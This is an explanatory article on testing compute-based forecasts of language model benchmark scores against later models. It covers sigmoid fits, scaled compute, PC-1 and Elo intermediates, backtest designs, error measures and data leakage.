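# Testing compute-based predictions of language model benchmark scores on later models

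## How is a benchmark prediction tested on later models?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on very large collections of writing. Developers and outside researchers use benchmarks to compare these models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. For example, GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems, and MMLU tests general knowledge. The score is usually the share of items a model gets right, written as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage.

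Models trained with more computation tend to score higher on benchmarks. Researchers use this pattern to predict the score of a model before anyone has trained it, by fitting a curve to the scores of existing models and extending it to larger amounts of computation. The quickest way to check whether these predictions are reliable is a backtest. The researcher picks a past cutoff date, fits the curve only to models from before that date, and compares its predictions with the scores of later models.

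### Training compute and the S-shaped curve

The usual measure of computation is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that it took to train a model. Unless stated otherwise, it covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers often leave the figure out of their publications, but anyone can approximate it from the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of training tokens D (the word fragments in the training text):

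C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, explains that the 6 comes from counting operations. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, because each layer of the network needs two further calculations of the same size, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token. Meta trained its open model Llama-2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones.

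Where N or D is secret, one can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed, and the share of that peak that real training runs reach, typically 30–50%. The result can be rough. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, sorts estimates into three grades, with 90% intervals of within a factor of 3, 10, or about 31. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is in the least precise grade.

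Training compute varies so much between models that forecasters work with its logarithm. The smallest and largest of the open models in one widely used collection differ by a factor of almost 50,000, or nearly five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A straight line through scores against log compute would eventually pass 100%, so most forecasters use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between two limits:

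score = σ(a + b × log10 C), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

The curve rises slowly at low compute, steeply in the middle, and slowly again near the top. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses the same shape for a later phase of training, also because the scores have an upper bound. Fitting the curve means finding the values of a and b that bring it closest to the known scores.

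Suppose a model trained with 10^23 FLOP scored 30% and another trained with 10^24 FLOP scored 50%. The inverse of σ is the logit, ln(score / (1 − score)). The logit of 30% is −0.85 and the logit of 50% is 0, so the slope b is 0.85 logits per order of magnitude of compute. The predicted logit at 10^25 FLOP is therefore 0.85, which σ converts to a score of 70%. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP later scores 76%, the forecast was 6 percentage points too low.

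The simple formula runs from 0% to 100%, but scores on many benchmarks have a narrower range. Guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test gets 25%, and a test with faulty answer keys may have a ceiling below 100%. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore fit y0 + L × σ(a + b × log10 C), where y0 is the floor and y0 + L is the ceiling. In the toy example, raising the floor from 0% to 25% changes the forecast at 10^25 FLOP from 70% to 83%, even though both curves pass exactly through the same two known scores.

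### Other things to predict from

Forecasters can also plot benchmark scores against variables other than compute. Some use a model's release date, which is public even when its compute is secret. Others use a summary of the model's general capability, and two such summaries appear repeatedly in the backtests.

Principal component analysis summarizes a table of numbers with a smaller set of numbers. In this case, the table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analysis subtracts each benchmark's average and then finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most across models. That sum is the first principal component, or PC-1. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied this analysis to 77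 open models and eight benchmarks. PC-1 accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three components together accounted for about 97%. They describe PC-1 as a weighted average of all the benchmarks and interpret it as general capability. The percentages depend on which models and benchmarks are included.

Elo ratings were first used in chess. On the website Chatbot Arena, users pick which of two models' answers they prefer, and a statistical procedure turns the wins and losses into a rating for each model. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 80 points above another should win about 61% of the time. That was roughly the gap between one version of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-2 70B chat model in February 2024. An Elo rating needs no benchmark results and has no upper limit, while PC-1 stops being informative once models reach the maximum score on all the benchmarks used to compute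 it. But a rating is meaningful only relative to the pool of models used to compute it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who forecast with both measures, suggest reading an Elo forecast as an estimate of how well a model would do if it had that rating relative to today's models.

Forecasts that use PC-1 or Elo often have two steps. First, a straight line predicts a future model's PC-1 or Elo from its release date or compute. Then a sigmoid converts that number into a benchmark score.

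### Why a close fit is weak evidence

The toy curve fits its two data points exactly, because a curve with two free numbers can pass through any two such points, but it still missed the next model's score by 6 points. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* states that the size of the errors on the data used for fitting is not a reliable guide to the size of forecast errors, which can be reliably estimated only from data not used in the fitting.

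*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compares a formula based on compute alone, which has three adjustable numbers, with one that treats parameters and tokens separately and has five. The five-number formula fit the known models more closely across the whole range, but it was not significantly better at predicting the model trained with the most compute from models trained with less.

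Testing a prediction on any data left out of the fit is better than not testing it, but some held-out data is much more informative than others. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, recommends testing a method in the situations where people will use it, and against reasonable alternatives. Holding out a random fifth of today's models is a poor test of forecasts for next year's largest models, because most of the held-out models will closely resemble models in the fitting data.

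### A backtest step by step

The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues is a good example because it involves most of the choices a researcher has to make. They took 38 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of open models' scores on six benchmarks.

They first sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted on the oldest group and tested on the second, then fitted on the two oldest and tested on the third, and finally fitted on the three oldest and tested on the newest. This expanding window gives three tests instead of the one that a single cutoff would give. Zhang and colleagues instead use a rolling window, fitting only on the period immediately before the one they predict.

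Each model then needs a compute figure. Because small models are cheaper to run, developers often train them on more text than would be most efficient, which makes raw FLOP counts hard to compare. Pimpale and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the lowest amount that, according to a published formula, would have reached the same accuracy at predicting text.

They wanted to predict the scores of the best available models, and a curve fitted to all models would predict a typical model's score. They therefore fitted their curves only to frontier models, which were those that no model with less compute had beaten on the benchmark for the compute-only forecast, and those that no earlier model had beaten for the date-only forecast. This discards most of the data, and they warn that the resulting error figures are noisy.

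After fitting the curve, the researcher predicts the later model's score by putting its known or estimated compute into the formula. This is easier than making a real forecast, where the forecaster has to guess the compute. Unlike a release date, the compute figure may be an estimate, and any error in it changes the predicted score. In the toy example, if the compute of the 10^25 FLOP model were uncertain by a factor of 3 either way, which is Epoch AI's best grade, the prediction would range from 61% to 78%. With the loosest grade, it would range from 40% to 89%. A miss of 6 points could therefore come entirely from the compute estimate, even if the curve were right.

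The last step is to subtract the predictions from the real scores and summarise the differences. Several different tests are called backtests or holdouts, so it helps to distinguish them before discussing those summaries.

### Four test designs

A date split holds out models released after a certain day, while a compute split holds out models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Newer models are often larger, but the two splits can still place the same model in different sets. BLOOM, from 2022, took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and Google's Gemma-2B, from 2024, took 7.2 × 10^22, less than a fifth as much. A date split at the end of 2023 would use BLOOM for fitting and Gemma-2B for testing. Ruan and colleagues split by compute, at the 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP of Llama-2 7B, so Gemma-2B was among their 47 fitting models and BLOOM was among their 30 test models.

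Gemma-2B also scored 42% on MMLU against BLOOM's 31%. Between the two models, developers had learned to get more out of each operation, and a date split can detect such changes. A compute split with models of all ages on both sides mostly misses them, because the curve is already fitted to small recent models that use the newer methods. It tests whether the curve keeps its shape at a scale beyond the fitting data.

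The purest compute splits stay within one family of models. Schaeffer and colleagues used Pythia, a set of eight model sizes trained on the same text, and predicted the scores of the one trained with the most compute from versions below a series of compute limits. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a similar check for coding benchmarks, with a curve fitted to runs below 6 × 10^21 FLOP and at most 32 attempts per problem. Since the training recipe hardly varies in these tests, a failed prediction suggests that the curve is wrong, but a success is little evidence that the curve will work for another developer's model two years later. Schaeffer and colleagues call their procedure backtesting although it does not use calendar dates, so the word alone is not enough to tell which kind of test someone ran.

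Conversely, Zhang and colleagues split by date but score only later models whose compute lies within the range of the earlier ones, to avoid extrapolating. Their test isolates change over time but does not show what happens at larger scales. A test covers both only if the held-out models are newer and larger than the models used for fitting. Most real forecasts involve both conditions, but when such a test fails, the cause could be either change over time or the increase in scale.

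The cutoff affects how hard the test is. On simple arithmetic, Ruan and colleagues found that their usual cutoff left so many nearly perfect scores in the fitting data that prediction was trivial, so they lowered it to a quarter. A cutoff that is too low is also a problem, because the curve is then fitted to scores that have barely started to rise.

A third design holds out the best scorers. Ruan and colleagues used it for two benchmarks of agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, because companies had not published the compute of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They set aside the top 10% on each benchmark, which put GPT-4 in both test sets and Claude 2 in one, and predicted those scores from the weaker models' principal components. This tests whether data from weaker models can predict the scores of stronger ones. It does not directly test prediction across time or compute,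 since a top scorer can be old or small. Removing the top scorers also tends to pull the fitted curve down, because it removes lucky models along with capable ones. In a harder version of the test, with the data split 80/20, the predictions for the held-out agents were somewhat too low, though that may have other causes.

In all three designs the researcher could have seen the test scores before making the predictions. Registering predictions in advance removes that possibility. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas, with every coefficient filled in, in May 2024, and then collected 20 models released between then and 1 September, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. By then they could no longer adjust the formula, the choice of benchmarks or the cutoff to suit the results. This is the strongest of the four designs, and it can test time and scale together if the new models are large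 enough, but it is slow and yields few data points. In this case, the registered formulas also described only a relationship between scores. They take a new model's scores on other benchmarks as input, so nobody could have computed the predicted numbers in May.

### Measuring the error

Suppose a method's predictions for three later models are off by 6, 2 and 10 percentage points. The mean absolute error is the average of these errors, 6 points. The mean squared error is the average of their squares, which is 0.0047 on the 0 to 1 scale. The root mean squared error, or RMSE, is the square root of that, 0.068 or 6.8 points. RMSE is a little higher than the mean absolute error here because squaring gives large errors more weight. Pimpale and colleagues report RMSE, while Ruan and colleagues report mean squared error, which can mislead a reader who skims because a value of 0.01 looks tiny but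 corresponds to an RMSE of 10 points. None of these measures shows whether predictions were too high or too low. A method that is always 6 points too low gets the same result as one that is sometimes 6 points too low and sometimes 6 points too high, although a forecaster could correct the first method by adding 6 points to each prediction.

Some studies measure error on a different scale. Schaeffer and colleagues predict the negative logarithm of the success rate and report the error as a fraction of the logarithm's true value. By this measure, the toy forecast of 70% has an error of 30% when the real score is 76%.

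Zhang and colleagues use coverage to test an estimated capability boundary, the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given training compute, rather than a prediction of any particular model's score. Their fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best models. They chose the 98th percentile over the maximum because of outliers. One small model whose name begins with "Benchmaxx" scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark where the next best model built on the same base got 36%. Overfitting to the test or leaked questions may explain the gap, but the researchers did not check.

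The coverage error of such a boundary is the percentage of later models at or below it minus the intended 98%. If 10 out of 200 later models lie above the line, coverage is 95% and the coverage error is −3 points. A negative value means that more than the intended 2% of later models lie above the boundary. Coverage error ignores how far each model lies from the line, so a coverage error of 2% is not comparable to an RMSE of 2 points. It can also be small for a method that ignores compute, so the sigmoid boundary's result is less impressive than it seems on its own. Averaged over six benchmarks and three date splits, the sigmoid boundary had a coverage error of 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a flat line at the same height for every model.

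### Leaks

A backtest is only as reliable as the separation between the data used to fit the prediction and the data used to test it. Information from the test data can leak into the fit in ways that are easy to overlook, which usually makes the measured error too low.

PC-1 is the standard example of an input that can leak information about later models or the target benchmark. Its weights come from a table of models and benchmarks. If that table includes models from after the cutoff, the weights reflect which benchmarks separate the newer models, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. If the table includes the target benchmark, the input contains part of the answer. When Pimpale and colleagues tested PC-1 as a predictor, they avoided both problems by recomputing it in each round from the data available up to that point and leaving out the target benchmark. Ruan and colleagues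 likewise computed the component weights, and the rule for filling in missing scores, from the fitting models only. For arithmetic tasks, they also dropped GSM8K from the inputs, because its maths word problems may test the skill they were trying to predict. Elo ratings can also leak information, because a rating downloaded today includes votes from after the cutoff, some of them comparisons with models that did not exist at the cutoff.

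When a developer publishes nothing about a model's size or hardware, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits sigmoids relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curves to find the compute that matches the model's scores. Using such an estimate to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular, because the predicted score would be close to the original one. Epoch AI labels these estimates and tells users to exclude them from that kind of analysis.

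The hardest leak of test data to prevent comes through the researcher's choices. A researcher who tries several formulas, cutoffs and sets of models, then reports the combination with the lowest test error, has used the test data to choose the method, even if no individual fit used it. With test sets this small, a combination can have the lowest error by luck. Armstrong advises fixing the criteria beforehand. Readers of a published backtest can rarely verify that this was done, which is the main reason to give extra weight to the few forecasts that were public before the models existed.

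## Does training compute predict later models better than release date does?

Pimpale and colleagues compared compute and release date using the same benchmarks and the same kind of backtest. Compute predicted the score of an ordinary later model better than release date did. For the best models, the two did almost equally well when the researchers predicted scores directly from either one, but release date did better when the researchers first predicted a general capability score.

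### The six forecasting routes

Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared one-step and two-step methods in a backtest of 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The six benchmarks were IFEval (following precise instructions), BBH (varied hard reasoning tasks), MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU).

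Each forecast starts from an input x, which is either the release date or the logarithm of training compute. The one-step route goes directly to the benchmark score:

score = σ(a + b × x)

The two-step route goes through an intermediate measure m, which is either Elo or PC-1:

m = c + d × x, then score = σ(a + b × m)

Two inputs, each with a direct route, a route through Elo and a route through PC-1, make six methods.

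### Scaled compute

This backtest uses the adjusted compute figures mentioned earlier rather than raw FLOP counts, to account for small models trained on more text than is efficient. The adjusted figure, called scaled compute, is the least compute that would have reached the model's predicted loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

The conversion needs a formula for loss. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted

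L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. Let g be the sum of those two terms, the part of the loss that more compute can remove.

Many combinations of N and D give the same g, and scaled compute is the cost of the cheapest one. Write u for A / N^α and v for B / D^β, so that u + v = g. Compute is 6ND, so a 1% increase in N costs as much as a 1% increase in D. The increase in N lowers u by about α% of its value, and the increase in D lowers v by about β% of its value. At the cheapest combination these two gains must be equal, because otherwise the developer could move some compute from one to the other and get a lower loss for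 the same money. Hence αu = βv, and together with u + v = g this gives

u = gβ / (α + β) and v = gα / (α + β)

Solving u = A / N^α for N and v = B / D^β for D gives the size and the amount of text of the cheapest equivalent model:

N = (A(α + β) / (gβ))^(1/α)

D = (B(α + β) / (gα))^(1/β)

Scaled compute is then C = 6ND, with these values of N and D in place of the model's own.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure and refitted the formula's constants. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The original paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflated the text term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their estimates are A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658 and E = 1.8172. With these constants, the formulas give the following figures for three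 real models and an invented one.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Scaled compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 4.5 × 10^22 |
| Invented 7B model | 7 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |

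The invented model uses 7.5 times as much compute as Llama-2 7B, but its scaled compute is only 2.3 times as high, because a model with seven billion parameters can gain only a limited amount from the extra text. Gopher has the opposite problem, too many parameters for its text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with, by their count, the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%. A curve based on raw compute would predict almost the same score for both, but Chinchilla's scaled compute is more than twice Gopher's.

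Scaled compute is very sensitive to g. Since N varies as g^(−1/α) and D as g^(−1/β), C varies roughly as g^(−5.6), and a 10% lower g corresponds to about 80% more compute. The unrounded original constants give 6.6 × 10^22 for Llama-2 7B and 2.4 × 10^23 for the invented model, 1.5 and 2.3 times the values in the table. The change is larger for models with more text per parameter, so the choice of constants can affect a backtest. If every model's figure changed by the same factor, the fitted curve would shift sideways and the forecasts would stay the same.

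Scaled compute also corrects only for the balance between parameters and training text. Two models with the same number of parameters (N) and amount of training text (D) have the same scaled compute, even if one is three years newer and was trained on much cleaner data.

### The two tests

In one test, Pimpale and colleagues used all the models and only the sigmoid step. They fitted a sigmoid from each predictor to older models' benchmark scores, then used it to predict later models' scores from their actual values of that predictor. The errors are RMSEs on the 0 to 1 scale.

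| Predictor, all models | RMSE |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo | 0.080 |
| Scaled compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

In this test, predicting later models' scores from training compute gives an error 4.4 percentage points lower than predicting them from release date. PC-1 and Elo give even lower errors, but nobody could have used them to forecast a model's scores before its release. PC-1 requires the model's results on other benchmarks and Elo requires its rating from users, and these exist only once people can run the model.

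In the other test, the researchers predicted benchmark scores from compute or release date, for frontier models only. For the two-step methods, they also had to predict Elo or PC-1.

| Input, frontier models | Direct | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |

Compute still predicts better on the direct route, but by only 0.6 points, which is too little to mean much with so few models. Release date predicts better on both two-step routes, by 2.3 points through PC-1 and 10.2 points through Elo. The researchers defined the frontier separately for each input, so the two rows may not contain exactly the same models, which is another reason to ignore small differences between them.

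Some of the error in both tests may come from faulty marking rather than from the forecasts. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, reported in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) that its program for marking MATH Level 5 had rejected many correct answers. A model had to end with a fixed sentence containing its answer, and it got no credit if it put the answer in a box, as mathematicians often do. When Hugging Face re-marked all 3,751 submitted models, the average score rose by 4.66 points. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled.

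The correction came out ten days before Apollo Research published the forecasting study, so the backtest probably used the old scores. One of its models was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a leaderboard user, ChuckMcSneed, had already questioned this model's maths score because it was so far below the base model's. A forecast that was right about the model's ability would have counted as much too high. The wrong scores should distort the all-model test more, since a model with a wrongly low score is unlikely to qualify as a frontier model. They could also distort results for the other five benchmarks, because the maths scores help determine PC-1 when one of those benchmarks is the target.

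### Why date does better on frontier models

An input can explain differences between scores only to the extent that the input itself varies. A much larger dataset shows how much this matters. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them from the same leaderboard. They fitted

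logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log10 C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

to scores on MMLU-Pro, after correcting them for guessing. Multiplying compute by ten adds 0.79 logits for a given developer and period. Moving from the earliest of their three periods to the latest adds 0.69 logits at the same compute. Those two effects are similar in size, but the models differ far more in compute than in age. The model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as the one at the 5th, and that gap is worth about 2.5 logits.

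Mertens and colleagues attribute 32% of the variation in scores to compute, and between 3% and 10% to the release period, depending on which models they include. These figures describe the models used in the fit, with no held-out test, but they agree with the all-model backtest. Compute separates strong models from weak ones much better than release date does when a dataset mixes large and small models from every period.

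A date curve predicts the same score for a large model and a small one released on the same day, so it must be wrong for at least one of them when their scores differ. Meta released Llama-2 in several sizes at once, all trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the 70B version took ten times as much compute as the 7B. The 70B model scored 30% on the corrected MMLU-Pro scale. The regression's slope implies a score of about 16% for a model with a tenth of the compute.

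Restricting the test to frontier models removes most of this problem. A model that beats all earlier ones tends to be larger as well as newer, so release date works as a rough substitute for compute. Epoch AI notes that general capability correlates strongly with both compute and release date.

This explains why the gap closes on the direct routes, but not why date pulls ahead on the two-step routes. Substituting the straight line into the sigmoid helps here:

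σ(a + b × (c + d × x)) = σ((a + bc) + bd × x)

The result is another sigmoid in x, with intercept a + bc and slope bd. Suppose Elo rises by 80 points a year and 80 Elo points correspond to 0.5 logits on some benchmark. The two-step forecast is then an ordinary date curve with a slope of 0.5 logits a year, which a direct fit could also have found. So when forecasting through PC-1 reduces the error of the date forecasts from 0.125 to 0.082, the improvement comes from better estimates of the intercept and slope, since the curve is no more flexible and uses no additional facts about the later model.

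A direct fit must estimate both from a few frontier scores on one benchmark, so a single unusual result can change the whole curve. In the two-step method, the trend over time comes from Elo or PC-1, which are less noisy because they average over many votes or several benchmarks. Apollo Research says that predicting the intermediate measure separately partly compensates for the small number of frontier models.

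When compute was the input, predicting scores through PC-1 was slightly more accurate than predicting them directly, but going through Elo raised the error from 0.119 to 0.197. Most of that increase probably comes from the straight line used to predict Elo from compute. In the all-model test, the curve from a model's actual Elo to its score had an error of only 0.080, although the two tests cover different models. Compute may predict Elo poorly because people's preferences depend heavily on the training after pre-training, when developers teach a model to answer helpfully and in a pleasant style. Pre-training compute doesn't include this later training. Developers got better at it over time, so a recent small model can have a higher rating than an older one trained with much more compute.

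### What date adds to compute

In the previous section, Gemma-2B beat BLOOM on MMLU with less than a fifth of the compute. Using scaled compute would, if anything, widen that compute gap, because Gemma-2B is a small model trained on a lot of text. Its advantage must come from something that neither FLOP count includes, such as better data or training methods. Researchers usually call such improvements algorithmic progress and express them as the factor by which the compute needed for a given score has fallen.

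In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, the period effect between early 2023 and late 2024 is 0.69 logits. Dividing this by the compute slope of 0.79 gives 0.88 orders of magnitude, equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 7.5, or roughly three to four times a year. The middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, already had an effect of 0.70 logits, so their estimates show no further gain at fixed compute in the last period. A date curve assumes a steady yearly gain, but in these estimates the part of the gain that compute does not explain was very uneven.

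Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a faster rate by a different method. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability number for each of 179 models and assumed that

capability = k × ln C + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods and data. Fitting k to all models at once would mix up the two causes, because compute and methods improved together. They therefore estimated k within three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b then rose by 0.297 a year, which means that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

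Their range runs from 1 to 50, mainly because the three generations give different values of k. The Llama 3.1 models alone imply a factor of 20, and Ho and colleagues say they do not know why. They also estimate that overall frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Their central figures imply that about half of this improvement would have happened without any increase in compute, and the low and high ends of their range give shares of a fifth and nine tenths.

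Mertens and colleagues find a larger role for compute at the frontier. They compared Llama-2 70B, the best model in their first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in their last. Llama-2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a difference of about 2.5 logits. They attribute 2.9 logits to extra compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the difference between developers. The remaining −1.3 means GPT-4.5 scored lower than expected from its compute, release date and developer.

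I would not rely much on that breakdown, because OpenAI has not published the model's compute, and the figure of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP is based on an outside website's estimates of the model's size and training text. If the true figure were ten times lower, compute's contribution would fall to 2.1 logits and most of the puzzling shortfall would disappear. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any models from that website, and compute remained the main source of improvement at the frontier.

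Compute and release date leave a large part of the differences between models unexplained. Mertens and colleagues studied models from ten major developers and found that, after adjusting for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. At their estimated slope, this is the difference between scoring 50% and 78%. Even a perfect curve based on both compute and date would often miss by many points, so some of the errors in the backtest must come from this spread.

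### Missing compute figures

Forecasters often have to rely on release date because the training compute of the models that matter most is secret. Denain (2025) notes in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that Epoch AI's compute trends leave out many of the top performers, including OpenAI's o1, because their compute has not been estimated. Epoch AI staff say in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. A compute curve fitted to the remaining models therefore describes mostly open models and may not hold for those from frontier companies.

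Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings partly because both are public for most frontier models. For their main forecasts, which cover agent benchmarks up to early 2027, they predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark score from Elo. This method had an error of 0.095 in the frontier test. Using PC-1 instead of Elo gave a lower error, 0.082, but requires comparable results on a shared set of benchmarks for every model.

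The backtest also gave compute an advantage because the researchers could use the later model's actual training compute. A real forecaster usually has to estimate it by extrapolating past growth in compute, so the forecast depends on the release date anyway. Compute adds information only if the forecaster knows something about the future model besides its date, such as how many chips its developer has ordered.

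### If compute growth slows down

Release date and training compute have predicted frontier models' scores about equally well, partly because compute has grown so steadily. Suppose that compute grows tenfold every year, which adds 0.79 logits to scores, and that better methods add another 0.40 a year. A curve fitted to date then rises by 1.19 logits per year, and a curve fitted to compute rises by 1.19 logits per tenfold increase, because each tenfold increase came with a year of better methods. Both curves fit the past models perfectly, so no backtest on those models could distinguish them.

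Now suppose that compute only triples in the following year, while methods improve as before. A frontier score of 50% then rises to 69%, but the date curve predicts 77% and the compute curve predicts 64%.

The compute curve is too low in this example only because the example assumes that methods keep improving at the old pace. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that this pace might not hold. Some innovations save much more compute in large models than in small ones, so measured progress can speed up just because developers are building larger models. The paper concludes that growth in compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress. If the gain from better methods shrinks in proportion to the growth in compute, the score in the example rises only to the 64% that the compute curve predicts.

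*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower compute growth would affect a well-known date trend. The research organisation METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the agents can complete at a given success rate. The time horizon and compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. In the paper's model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so the time horizon's growth must be proportional to compute growth. Under OpenAI's projection of its own compute, agents in this model would reach a time horizon of one month at 80% reliability seven years later than the date trend implies.

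That delay depends on their assumption about where algorithmic progress comes from, and they describe their experimental support for it as limited. The model also assumes there is no feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research without additional compute. If there were such a loop, the compute forecast would be too low, and the date trend might be too.

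## Why do a model's other benchmark scores predict better than its compute?

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can turn out very different, but a curve based on compute predicts the same score for both. Their scores on other benchmarks reflect much of the difference, which is probably the main reason PC-1 predicted later models better than compute did in the all-model test of the previous section. However, nobody can measure a model's scores on other benchmarks until after training.

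### Two models with the same compute

Phi-2 and Pythia-12B each took between 2.1 and 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train. In the data that Ruan and colleagues collected, Phi-2 scores 58% on MMLU and 49% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Pythia-12B scores 26% on MMLU, about what guessing would get, and 12% on HumanEval. Phi-2's developers used synthetic text from other models for training, and the FLOP count excludes the compute used to generate it.

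Large models show the same pattern. Falcon-180B took 11 times as much compute as Qwen1.5-14B, and both score between 69% and 70% on MMLU.

### How the method works

Researchers usually study scaling by training a series of models of increasing size with one recipe. Few can afford this, and most published model families have only three to five sizes. Ruan and colleagues instead used models that others had already released, and called the resulting formulas observational scaling laws.

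The method first summarises each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks with three principal components (PC-1 to PC-3), which together account for about 97% of the variation between models. PC-1 gives every benchmark a positive weight. PC-2 weights maths and programming positively and common-sense tests negatively, so it distinguishes models that are relatively good at maths and programming from those relatively good at common sense. PC-3 mostly reflects programming.

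One formula then converts the components into the score on a new target benchmark, with the same coefficients for every family of models:

score = σ(a + b1 × PC1 + b2 × PC2 + b3 × PC3)

A second formula links the components to compute, with separate coefficients for each family f:

PC1 = c_f + d_f × log10 C

PC-2 and PC-3 have formulas of the same form. Substituting the second formula into the first, and leaving out PC-2 and PC-3 for simplicity, gives

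score = σ((a + b1 × c_f) + b1 × d_f × log10 C)

This is the familiar compute curve, but its intercept and slope now depend on the family. A single curve for all models would be correct only if every family converted compute into capability in the same way, but the measured slope d_f ranges from 0.13 for Meta's older OPT models to 0.58 for CodeLlama. On the fitted lines, a Llama-2 model would need about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP to match the PC-1 of 0.40 that a model from the first Qwen family reaches with 10^23 FLOP. Ruan and colleagues use the same kind of conversion in their charts, where they express each model's capability as the compute a Llama-2 model would need to match it on the target task.

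Phi-2 and Pythia-12B show what the first formula adds. For GSM8K, when models write out their reasoning before answering, the published version is

logit(score) = 5.03 × MMLU + 2.04 × ARC-C − 0.10 × HellaSwag + 0.96 × Winogrande + 1.75 × TruthfulQA − 2.39 × XWinograd + 2.58 × HumanEval − 4.77

Each name stands for the model's score on that benchmark, from 0 to 1. The three components no longer appear because each is a weighted sum of these scores. Putting in the two models' scores gives predictions of about 69% for Phi-2 and 6% for Pythia-12B, whereas any compute curve would predict nearly the same score for both.

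### Results of the compute split

Ruan and colleagues tested the formulas on the compute split described earlier, fitting them on 47 smaller models and testing them on 30 larger ones. They compared the formulas with a single sigmoid in raw compute for all families. Four of the target tasks came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, and earlier researchers had called these four "emergent" because small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues lowered the compute limit for the fitting models to a quarter of its usual value.

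The other target was GSM8K with three prompting methods. Plain prompting shows the model a few example questions with answers. Chain-of-thought prompting shows it eight examples with worked reasoning. Self-consistency samples five chains of thought and combines their answers.

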